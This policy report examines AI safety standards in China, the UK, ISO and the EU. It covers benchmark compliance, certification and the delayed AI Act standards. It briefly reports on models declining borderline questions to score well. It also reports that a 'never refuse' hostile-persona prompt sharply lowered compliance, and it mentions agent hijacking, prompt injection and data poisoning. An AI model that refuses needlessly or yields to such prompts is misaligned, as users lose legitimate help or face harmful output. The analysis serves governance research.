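*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of models against the standard. It put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. The paper comes from Tongji University in Shanghai, which did not help draft the standard, but the test is only partly independent of the drafters because 2,100 of the questions came from a public test suite by two of them, Fudan University and CESI.

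Five of the 11 non-Chinese models met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3%, slightly above Alibaba's Qwen3 at 98.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored 95.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short at 84.2%. The Chinese models DeepSeek-7B (86.4%) and Yi-34B from 01.AI (73.2%) also fell short, and the developers of both helped draft the national standard. Cui and colleagues point out that Yi-34B is older than TC260-003.

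Chinese models did better on average in every category. The gap was widest on socialist core values and on questions about the Chinese constitution, and narrow on commercial violations. American developers presumably did not train their models to meet Chinese law, so a large part of the test must overlap with ordinary safety training. Some models also scored well partly by declining borderline questions.

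When the researchers then told models to adopt a persona hostile to Chinese rules and never to refuse, average compliance fell from 92.8% to 76.0%. The drop was much smaller for Chinese models (97.0% to 90.6%) than for the others (88.6% to 61.4%). The standard's assessment method doesn't require this kind of test. A fixed list of questions can therefore understate the risk, as it did in the agent-hijacking tests.

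Grading is also uncertain. Three legal experts judged 249 sampled answers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.61 (kappa). A model that scores 91% with one group of graders could therefore fail with another.

### Agents and other work in 2026

In July 2026 China approved the drafting of a mandatory national standard on the security of AI agents offered to the public. According to *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (Yi, 2026), the CAC is in charge, and China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT/CC lead the drafting. The standard is meant to turn risks such as leaked information, misused tools and agents that depart from the user's intentions into requirements that a laboratory can test. Regulators could use the result to decide which products may enter the market. NIST has so far produced only voluntary guidance on the same problems. The Chinese standard is still unfinished, so nobody can tell yet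 whether it will set a maximum success rate for attacks.

Standards that help agents work together are further along. *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026) describes seven standards, released in June, for how agents identify themselves, find one another and use outside tools. They include the "digital ID cards" reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

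China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a July draft that would grade AI applications by risk. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and might reserve the thorough procedure for high-risk models. The draft could provide a basis for doing so. In September the government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which sets out principles, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

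### What other governments could copy

TC260 shows that a committee with many company members can agree on pass marks quickly when a regulator is waiting to use them. European committees were still drafting when the Chinese standard took effect. The Chinese standard's limit on wrongful refusals is particularly worth copying.

The obvious objection to the standard is that it serves censorship. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identified information control as a central goal of China's AI rules, and the standard applies its heaviest testing requirements to the group of risks that includes the political ones. Another government could keep the method and replace the listed risks with others, such as dangerous medical advice. It should be much more careful about copying the CAC's discretion, because a regulator that can withhold acceptance after unpublished tests, without publishing its reasons, can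 suppress whatever it likes in the name of safety.

Companies can also train their models for the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but does not tell companies to hold back separate questions for the final assessment. Specialised agencies now help companies pass, according to a Wall Street Journal report listed by Ben's Bites. The CAC's own questions partly solve this problem, since a company cannot train on questions it has not seen. But outsiders cannot see those questions either, so they cannot judge their quality.

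Companies may hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders said in 2024 that almost none did. Chinese users can look up an app's filing number but not its score, and the public cannot see which models needed several attempts. A government that wanted the benefits of this system without its secrecy would have to publish the results, have someone other than the developer write the final questions, and set a separate pass mark for each serious risk.

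## Two published standards: ETSI's AI security baseline and ISO/IEC 42001

Unlike TC260, most standards committees have no regulator waiting to use their work, so they publish a text and hope that companies, buyers or governments will adopt it. Two such committees have finished standards that cover large language models. ETSI's standard deals with attacks on AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an organisation manages its AI. Neither sets a maximum failure rate for a model.

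### From British research to a European standard

ETSI's standard began as British government guidance. In November 2023 the National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the guidelines into a draft code of practice and commissioned research to support it.

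DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, published in May 2024, summarises that research. A risk assessment found weaknesses at every stage of an AI system's life and collected 22 examples of attacks, though only a few had happened outside research. A literature review gathered 45 different recommendations from 67 sources. DSIT also commissioned a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and 13% weren't sure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build particular security features into their products, 39% said no and 33% didn't know.

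The survey makes a better case for a standard than the list of attacks does, because customers who don't know what to ask for can't reward a supplier that provides it. A published list of requirements would help them, but the survey could not show which requirements would stop an attack.

The consultation ran from May 15 to August 9, 2024, and drew 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Only 45% thought the code gave enough detail. DSIT declined to add sub-provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide. Some respondents wanted the requirements made mandatory immediately, but DSIT kept them voluntary, citing the support for its plan.

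DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on January 31, 2025, with an added thirteenth principle on disposing of models and data. DSIT took the code to ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. On April 23, ETSI (2025) announced TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. The committee responsible had first met in December 2023. In *Polish presidency AI workshop*, its chair, Cadzow (2025), counted 16 publications by May 2025.

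A full European Standard needs wider approval. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted on the text in a procedure that ran from September 8 to December 8, 2025. ETSI adopted it on the last day as EN 304 223. National bodies then had until September 30, 2026, to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Going from consultation draft to European Standard took just under 19 months, which is quick, but ETSI had started with a text that a government had already written and consulted on.

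The final standard weakened some of the 2024 draft's requirements. The draft required operators to be able to restore a compromised system to a known good state, but the final standard only recommends this. A requirement to review staff training material at least every six months became a requirement to review it "regularly". The final standard has no equivalent to the draft's requirement for "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes", which resembles the control that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others later urged on NIST. However, the final standard requires logging, which the draft only recommended.

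### What the standard asks of a language model

The 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal, including training, threat analysis, supply chains, testing and monitoring. Most of the duties fall on "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "System Operators", who deploy it.

The broadest security requirement is hard to test. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires both groups to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The provision does not specify which attacks to test, how many attempts to allow or what attack success rate is acceptable. The agent in the government's hijacking test might pass or fail depending on whether the assessor used published attacks or new ones. On a strict reading, every model in Gray Swan's competition would fail, because participants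 hijacked each one at least once.

A provision on permissions is much easier to check. When an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions there must be "only provided as required for functionality" and someone must assess their risks. An assessor can compare what an agent needs to do with what it is able to do. For example, an agent that only summarises email does not need to be able to delete it. A general assistant is harder to assess, because almost any permission is useful for something its owner might ask for.

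The easiest provision to check is that developers "should" keep an audit log of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything. An assessor could open the log, but because this is a recommendation, a developer without one would not fail. A separate requirement to keep an audit trail covering a system's prompts may let the assessor ask for much the same record.

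Prompt injection appears in the standard's introduction but in none of its provisions. The provision on analysing threats names three other attacks, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in training data. The standard's 25 references do not include the government's hijacking evaluation, which came out two weeks before the British code. One requirement should still help, because developers who identify a threat they cannot resolve must tell the operators, who must tell users. A company deploying an agent would at least learn that its model's resistance to planted instructions is imperfect, though the standard does not require the developer to say how imperfect it is.

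Developers must also test everything they release "as part of a security assessment process". An assessor can confirm that testing took place, but the standard sets no passing score. It recommends but does not require independent testers and new tests after a major update.

ETSI has planned two documents that could make the standard more precise. The first, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity. In January, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), by the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development. TS 104 216 can specify how an assessor examines each provision, but a maximum success rate for attacks would be a new requirement. The second document is a report on generative AI. ETSI (2026) promised that it would include more prescriptive specifications "where necessary", on subjects such as deepfakes, confidentiality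 and copyright.

### Does anyone have to follow it?

Probably no law requires companies to follow the ETSI standard. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists "None" under the directives or regulations connected with it. National endorsement does not change this, because national standards are also voluntary. A different committee, CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, is writing the standards meant to give companies a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

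Purchasers could do more. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the British codes as voluntary guidance but says the government is moving towards using procurement and product regulation to raise security. The ETSI standard recommends that companies check whether their outside AI providers follow it. A large buyer could make this a contract term that binds its whole supply chain, like the General Services Administration's proposed clause.

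Britain published a voluntary security code for internet-connected consumer products in 2018 and later built on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which set mandatory requirements. In 2024 DSIT said it would monitor uptake of the AI code and consider whether regulation was needed. If the AI code follows the same route, its provisions on permissions and logs could become law almost unchanged, but the provision on withstanding attacks could not, because a company would have no way of knowing whether it complied.

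### ISO/IEC 42001: managing AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, six years after their joint committee on AI began work. It is a management-system standard, so each organisation decides what its AI should achieve.

Experts in a working group write the first drafts of an ISO/IEC standard, and the committee's national members comment on them. The draft then goes to national standards bodies for a 12-week vote, and a final draft may go to a second vote of eight weeks. Each country has one vote, whatever the size of its AI industry. To pass, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions do not count. If all 39 members participating in August 2024 voted on a draft and no other country did, ten negative votes would block it.

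The main requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must decide which of its AI activities the system covers, adopt a policy, and assign responsibility to named people. It must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals and society, then plan how to deal with them. It must train staff, keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any failures.

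An annex adds 38 controls in nine groups, including data, the AI system life cycle, information for users, and relations with suppliers and customers. The organisation compares its plans with this list and must justify any control it leaves out. One control calls for measures to verify that a system works as intended, but the organisation chooses the measures and the criteria.

Suppose the company behind the invented dosage chatbot adopts ISO/IEC 42001. It identifies overdoses as a risk, puts a doctor in charge, sets a limit of 5% dangerous answers, measures 4% and reviews the figure every quarter. An auditor could question how the company chose 5%, but the standard sets no maximum. The company could therefore conform to it with a chatbot that gives four times as many dangerous answers as the invented medical standard allows.

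### What a certificate covers

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which first reviews the company's documents and then checks, through interviews and samples of records, whether staff do what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly audits in between.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, adding to an older standard for all bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must use auditors who understand both AI and auditing, and must allow enough time for the work. This should make it harder for a firm used to auditing factories to approve an AI developer after a brief review of its paperwork. But these auditors still examine management systems, and whether anyone should accredit people to evaluate the models themselves is a separate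 question.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001, half a year before 42006 came out. The certificate shows that an outside auditor found working processes for identifying and managing AI risks at the company. This is useful to a hospital considering Claude, which could not easily investigate those processes alone. But the certificate does not measure how often Claude gives dangerous advice. In Healey and colleagues' study the next year, Claude Opus 5.5 did better on the plain insulin question than any other system but still failed about a third of the time, a result compatible with a valid certificate.

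Opus 5.5 did not exist in January 2025, so the auditors could not have examined it. A certificate of this kind remains valid when the model changes because it does not certify any particular model. The 299 clean answers in the invented medical standard are evidence about a single version, and a buyer would want both kinds of evidence.

Certification could still improve behaviour indirectly, because a company that has to record and review incidents may fix faults it would otherwise have missed. But careful companies are probably more likely to apply, so Anthropic's low failure rate relative to its competitors isn't evidence that the certificate helped. To measure the effect, researchers would have to test the models of certified and uncertified companies before and after certification.

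DSIT had little measured evidence on costs or benefits when it published its code. It said it believed the damage from a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about costs, 62% expected some, but very few supplied figures. DSIT could measure uptake by repeating its survey of 350 businesses. To find out whether the code works, it would also need to know how often attacks succeed against companies that follow it.

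### Who sits on the committees and who pays

Companies can join ETSI directly, and it has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries. At ISO and IEC, experts have to go through their national standards body, which sets its own rules about who may take part. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that this leaves independent experts and civil society groups with no formal way to participate directly. Some organisations can get "liaison" status on a committee, but their voting rights are so limited that they have to lobby voting members.

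The experts are usually paid by their employers rather than by either system, so the membership tends to reflect which employers expect a return. Large companies employ people who work only on standards, follow every proposal and submit many of their own. A charity that sends someone to the same meetings gives up part of a small staff for months or years. A public body can fill some of the gap, as DSIT did by bringing its own text to ETSI, but how well it represents the public depends on what its ministers want.

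AI developers have recently begun to hire for standards work. Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), which records a panel held in India that February, lists speakers responsible for standards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that companies like hers had not invested heavily in standards before, but that standards were now "an utmost priority" because regulation already refers to standards that do not exist yet. When a law relies on unwritten standards, the companies it regulates have a strong reason to help write them.

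ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, or about $250. ISO and its national members sell standards to help pay for their staff and meetings, whereas ETSI relies mainly on membership fees and gives its texts away. The price is trivial for a company seeking certification but more of an obstacle for a patients' group that wants to know what a chatbot maker's certificate means, especially as standards often refer to other standards that also cost money. People affected by a requirement should be able to read it, and a government that cites a standard in law could reasonably pay to make it free to read.

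### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo, legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, know these weaknesses and still prefer private standards to traditional regulation. They argue that an ideal system would be expert, precise, quick and accountable to voters, but that these qualities conflict. The procedures that keep an agency accountable also slow it down, and the people who understand a technology best often have a financial interest in it. They therefore consider it unfair to reject private standards for falling short of an ideal that no government meets either.

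Mueller and Yoo first warn that a mandatory specification binds everyone even if it turns out to be wrong, while a poor voluntary standard can lose to a better one. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect home devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers founded the World Wide Web Consortium because they were tired of how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force worked. A regulator could set a target for results instead of prescribing a design, as with air pollution, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that AI's many different risks can be measured so simply.

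They also think governments will struggle to get the knowledge they need. New PhDs in AI can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, and a few generalists at an agency could not cover medicine, cars and lending. People who build and deploy AI notice its failures first and know which fixes work.

Another part of the argument is that AI changes faster than laws do. The EU spent over a year drafting an AI Act for systems with specific purposes, then had to rework it when ChatGPT became popular. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with far less computing. Standards can also cross borders more easily than laws, so a company could build one system to a shared specification.

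Mueller and Yoo accept that some safety standards cost money and bring no immediate benefit. They expect companies to adopt them anyway, to prevent stricter regulation, to have evidence of reasonable care if sued, and to avoid public anger at rejecting a respected standard for a weaker one. The government would punish companies that falsely claim to follow a standard, stop companies from using standards committees against competitors, and retain the threat of regulation.

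Mueller and Yoo propose to counter industry capture with better procedure. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" by any important interest, after an effort to reconcile objections. Mueller and Yoo argue that if civil society groups made up 15% of a committee and most of them objected to a draft, the committee could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else supported it. They suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants instead, and paying for groups that cannot afford to attend. They also criticize ISO and IEC's restricted participation and paywalls.

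### Where the case is weak

A critic can accept the comparison with real governments and still object that the market forces in Mueller and Yoo's best examples are weakest for the standards that matter most to safety. Wi-Fi and the web succeeded partly because a device or browser that ignores the common standard doesn't work properly with others, but a chatbot can give dangerous advice about insulin and still work with other products. Etienne Chaponniere, who runs technical standards at Qualcomm, said on the panel in India that a telecoms company cannot ship a product that doesn't comply, whereas safety standards for AI "typically tend to trail the products".

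The two finished standards don't support the argument about speed very well either. ETSI started from a government draft and still took more than twice as long as California took to pass SB 243 or TC260 took to write its first pass marks. The ISO/IEC committee published its management standard six years after it began work. Both committees also left out the numbers, although a defender of the committees could fairly answer that California left out the difficult details too and that some of China's numbers are poorly chosen.

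Regulators could still set some measurable limits, though Mueller and Yoo are right that poor measurements can do harm. The invented dosage limit, a cap on wrongful refusals and a ban on unapproved payments are all simple enough to test. A regulator could set a limit for one serious harm without dictating how companies design their models, and it could still use a standards committee's test method.

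The threat of regulation is the weakest part of Mueller and Yoo's case. They cite growing hostility to regulators under the second Trump administration as a reason to rely less on government, but the same hostility makes the federal threat less believable. Threats from state legislatures and attorneys general have partly replaced it. But to make a credible threat, a government needs people who can tell when a voluntary standard is too weak, and that requires much of the expertise Mueller and Yoo expect it to lack.

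## The EU AI Act's harmonised standards and their delay

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the EU asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical standards by April 2025. By late October 2026, the two bodies had published one of these standards. The EU has postponed the requirements, some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028.

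### How the Act delegates the details

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, and the AI Act does the same. It treats a system as high-risk if the provider intends it for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, education, public benefits or border control, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check. The high-risk rules cover a language model when someone builds it into such a system, for example to rank job applicants. The invented dosage chatbot would probably be high-risk too, as a medical device. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. As of October 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not requested any standards for those duties.

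For high-risk systems, the Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. Each draft goes to a public enquiry, where any interested party can comment, and then normally to a formal vote of the national members. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

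Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which, as the European Commission explains, shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, if an inspector suspects that a recruitment tool breaks the Act's rules on data quality, but the provider followed the cited standard, the inspector has to show that the tool breaks the law anyway. A provider that did not follow the standard can still comply, but it has to show that its data are good enough.

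In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not vote or write. For the final review, the Commission will use a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

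### Accuracy in a benefits office

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, an essay in the American law and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud. Some invented numbers show how much the two articles leave open.

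Suppose the agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 900 of the fraudulent claims (90%) and 4,950 of the honest ones (5%). The provider can truthfully declare an accuracy of 95%, although about 85% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. A more cautious setting that flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and 1% of the honest ones would wrongly accuse 990 people instead of 4,950, but miss 400 frauds instead of 100. Which setting is "appropriate" depends on how much harm a false accusation does compared with a missed fraud, which the Act does not specify.

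The Act also doesn't specify how much review counts as enough oversight. At the first setting, officials must review 5,850 flagged claims. If they spend ten minutes on each, the work takes 975 hours. At 30 seconds each, it takes 49 hours, but the officials will probably approve most of the flags without checking them. Just Security points out that the accuracy and oversight requirements can also conflict, because the most accurate system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. An official can follow a short scoring formula more easily than a language model's output based on the whole file.

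JTC 21's standards are meant to settle at least some of this. CEN and CENELEC keep working drafts confidential, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details to their national standards body. The evidence about what the accuracy standard will contain is therefore indirect. Apart from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' prediction that it will leave thresholds to providers, the main evidence is Commission officials' review of all the drafts in February 2025. They found that one of the main problems was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

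A standard that let each provider choose its own threshold would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's rule against arbitrary choices. A plausible compromise would specify which error rates to measure and how, and require the provider to justify its limit. Two laboratories could then agree that a system that screens benefit claims wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants, but neither could fail the system for that error rate.

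### Missed deadlines and new dates

The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records most of the delay. The table adds dates from the Commission and the standards bodies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
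| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt exceptional measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | The EU publishes the law postponing the high-risk rules |
| October 2026 | The first requested standard appears, on quality management |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules start for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and public benefits |
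| August 2, 2028 | Rules start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures. The two bodies' technical boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would still comment on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the standard would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address any enquiry comments in the next version.

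This last step could allow a flawed standard to be published. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a test for accuracy ignores differences between ethnic groups. If the national members approve the draft anyway, the standard could appear uncorrected. The Commission could still refuse to cite it, but that would delay the standards again, so officials would be under some pressure to accept a standard they knew to be imperfect.

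The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive uses and a year for regulated products. Its preamble gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The EU published it on July 24, 2026, nine days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the standards are still missing.

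The later dates also temporarily exempt more systems from the rules. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A benefits system launched in November 2027 could qualify, but the same system launched a month later would have to comply at once. Companies often update systems built on language models, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether authorities treat a new version of the underlying model as a significant change.

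According to the European Parliament, only the quality-management standard had been published by October 21, 2026, and the rest were still in development. The published standard has no legal effect under the Act until the Commission cites it. The Commission had cited no AI Act standards by February 2026, and the Parliament's timeline lists no citation since. Because the quality-management standard is a management-system standard, a provider that follows it would still have no official measure of accuracy.

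### Why the standards are late

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the deadline was unrealistic. In October 2026 the Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), but JTC 21 had less than two years. At the six-year average, a standard requested in May 2023 would appear in May 2029, nine months after the last of the postponed rules takes effect. The Commission also sent its request 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the committee had to begin work while legislators were still changing the requirements.

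Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, offered further reasons for the delay in 2025. The Commission wanted many complex standards at once, the standards bodies had limited resources, and a large and diverse committee had to reach consensus. Some of the requirements also had no existing state of the art to draw on. Smith notes that other sectors have had similar trouble. The revision of the European cement standard, for example, has been under way for more than a decade.

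The cement example weakens the argument that the standards are late because the science is missing, since cement has been well understood for a long time. But the order in which the AI standards are appearing supports that argument. The quality-management standard came first, and companies have written quality-management procedures for decades. Nobody has comparable experience in measuring whether a language model is accurate enough for a particular use or whether an official can really oversee it. Existing international standards helped less than the committee might have hoped. The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable even for quality management, because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's.

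A shortage of labour may also have contributed to the delay, although the Commission has paid for some of the work. StandICT.eu, a programme it supports, has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts on all kinds of digital standards. That is roughly €7,800 each, which might buy two or three weeks of a specialist's time. However, the technical boards responded to the delay by giving the drafting to fewer people rather than recruiting more, which suggests they thought a large committee was struggling to produce a text together.

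The voting rules explain little of the delay, since the formal vote comes at the end and the most delayed drafts had not reached the public enquiry by either deadline. Reaching agreement inside the working groups probably took much more of the time. Any dispute over the exceptional measures came too late to have caused the missed deadlines.

Some participants may have delayed the standards because they benefit from vague or late ones. Just Security notes that companies in the working groups have an incentive to keep specifications loose. Nothing published about JTC 21 shows that companies deliberately slowed its work, but outsiders cannot read the minutes to check. Providers that want legal certainty, however, have good reason to want the standards soon.

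### Who the experts work for

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that has studied JTC 21, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that AI standard-setting "remains heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public.

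The Commission replied that it has no official statistics on whom the experts represent. It pointed instead to a March 2025 questionnaire by a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also defended industry's role, saying that companies have the necessary technical knowledge and will be the standards' main users.

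Both accounts may be true. A count of experts gives the same weight to someone who drafts text every week and someone who rarely attends, so a few large companies could do much of the writing without supplying most of the members. The "independent" category is also a problem, because a consultant working for a technology company might choose it. Outsiders can't check either side's claim, because the survey results are on a restricted platform and the membership list there shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

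Groups representing wider interests have some influence. The association Small Business Standards leads the working group on the quality-management standard. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation leads the work on inclusiveness. These three groups and an environmental coalition share EU grants averaging about €4.2 million a year, which have to cover standards of every kind, from batteries to building materials. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for them to take part.

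### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The legal dispute began with two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor how standards bodies write them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing such standards on request. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing these standards should be open too.

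The Commission disagreed, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard, so the ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that sell their standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every AI provider from the committee.

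This is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but it doesn't justify leaving the conflicts undisclosed. The European Commission could ask the standards bodies to publish each expert's employer and main clients. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by citing a code of conduct that commits participants to transparency. The same code forbids participants who use information that is not in the official minutes to reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent. That rule may help experts speak freely, but it also makes it harder for the public to learn which companies asked for a weaker text.

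In her letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She called the issues significant because the standards could affect fundamental rights.

On November 25, 2026, she decided that there had been no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, had meaningfully reviewed their work and was trying to involve civil society more. But she urged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency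 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), an announcement published two days later, emphasised that request.

The finding clears the Commission's conduct but does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, and the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow her suggestions. The Commission's October reform proposal, which predates her decision, would impose new transparency duties on standards bodies, strengthen their obligation to include civil society and make standards developed under EU law free to read. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree to it, so it may come too late for most of the current AI drafts.

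### Do companies set the standard by default?

Just Security argues that when official standards are missing, companies set the standards in practice. A law requires accuracy or oversight in general terms, and the provider still has to show that its system complies, so it decides what to measure and what result is good enough, and documents those choices. When the system harms someone, courts and regulators will look at that documentation, partly because they have little else to use. The company's choices may then become the accepted meaning of the law.

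The essay illustrates the danger with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Immigrant families suffered disproportionately. Just Security argues that a published limit on errors, or a standard for human review, could have forced an earlier correction. That seems right only if someone outside the tax authority had also checked the error rate, because an agency that ignored the families' complaints might well have ignored a standard too.

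American employment law offers a more encouraging precedent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that create unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't define a disparity. In 1978 federal agencies issued guidelines that did. Under their "four-fifths" rule of thumb, if half of male applicants pass a test, a pass rate below 40% for women generally counts as evidence of a problem. The guidelines were written for pencil-and-paper tests and fit AI systems poorly, but they show that public agencies can put a number on a legal principle that also involves a value judgement.

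One weakness in the argument, which the essay partly concedes, is that a court can reject a provider's definition of accuracy, so a company that chose a convenient one could lose. Since Just Security published the essay, the Omnibus has also postponed to December 2027 the date from which providers must prove that their systems meet the high-risk requirements. Until then, the EU has no enforceable requirement for companies to interpret, and people flagged by a benefits system must rely on other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

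Even so, companies are already designing the systems they will sell in 2028 and have to choose their tests now. Missing standards may also matter more for AI than for other products. Until 2025, radio equipment makers had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity rules, so nearly all of them had to plan for an outside assessor instead of checking their own products. Under the AI Act, however, most providers of systems for sensitive uses may assess themselves even if there is no standard, which leaves them with no official measure to apply.

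Publishing the standards may not solve the problem. Just Security proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. An accuracy standard that lets each provider set its own threshold would fail that test. It might also strengthen the provider's position, because once the Commission cited the standard, authorities would have to presume that a system built to it was accurate enough.

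Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time without fixing this. More time is still useful if the drafts are nearly finished, but it will help much less if experts don't know how to measure what the law requires or if the committee is avoiding a decision about what harm is acceptable.

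### Could the Commission write the rules itself?

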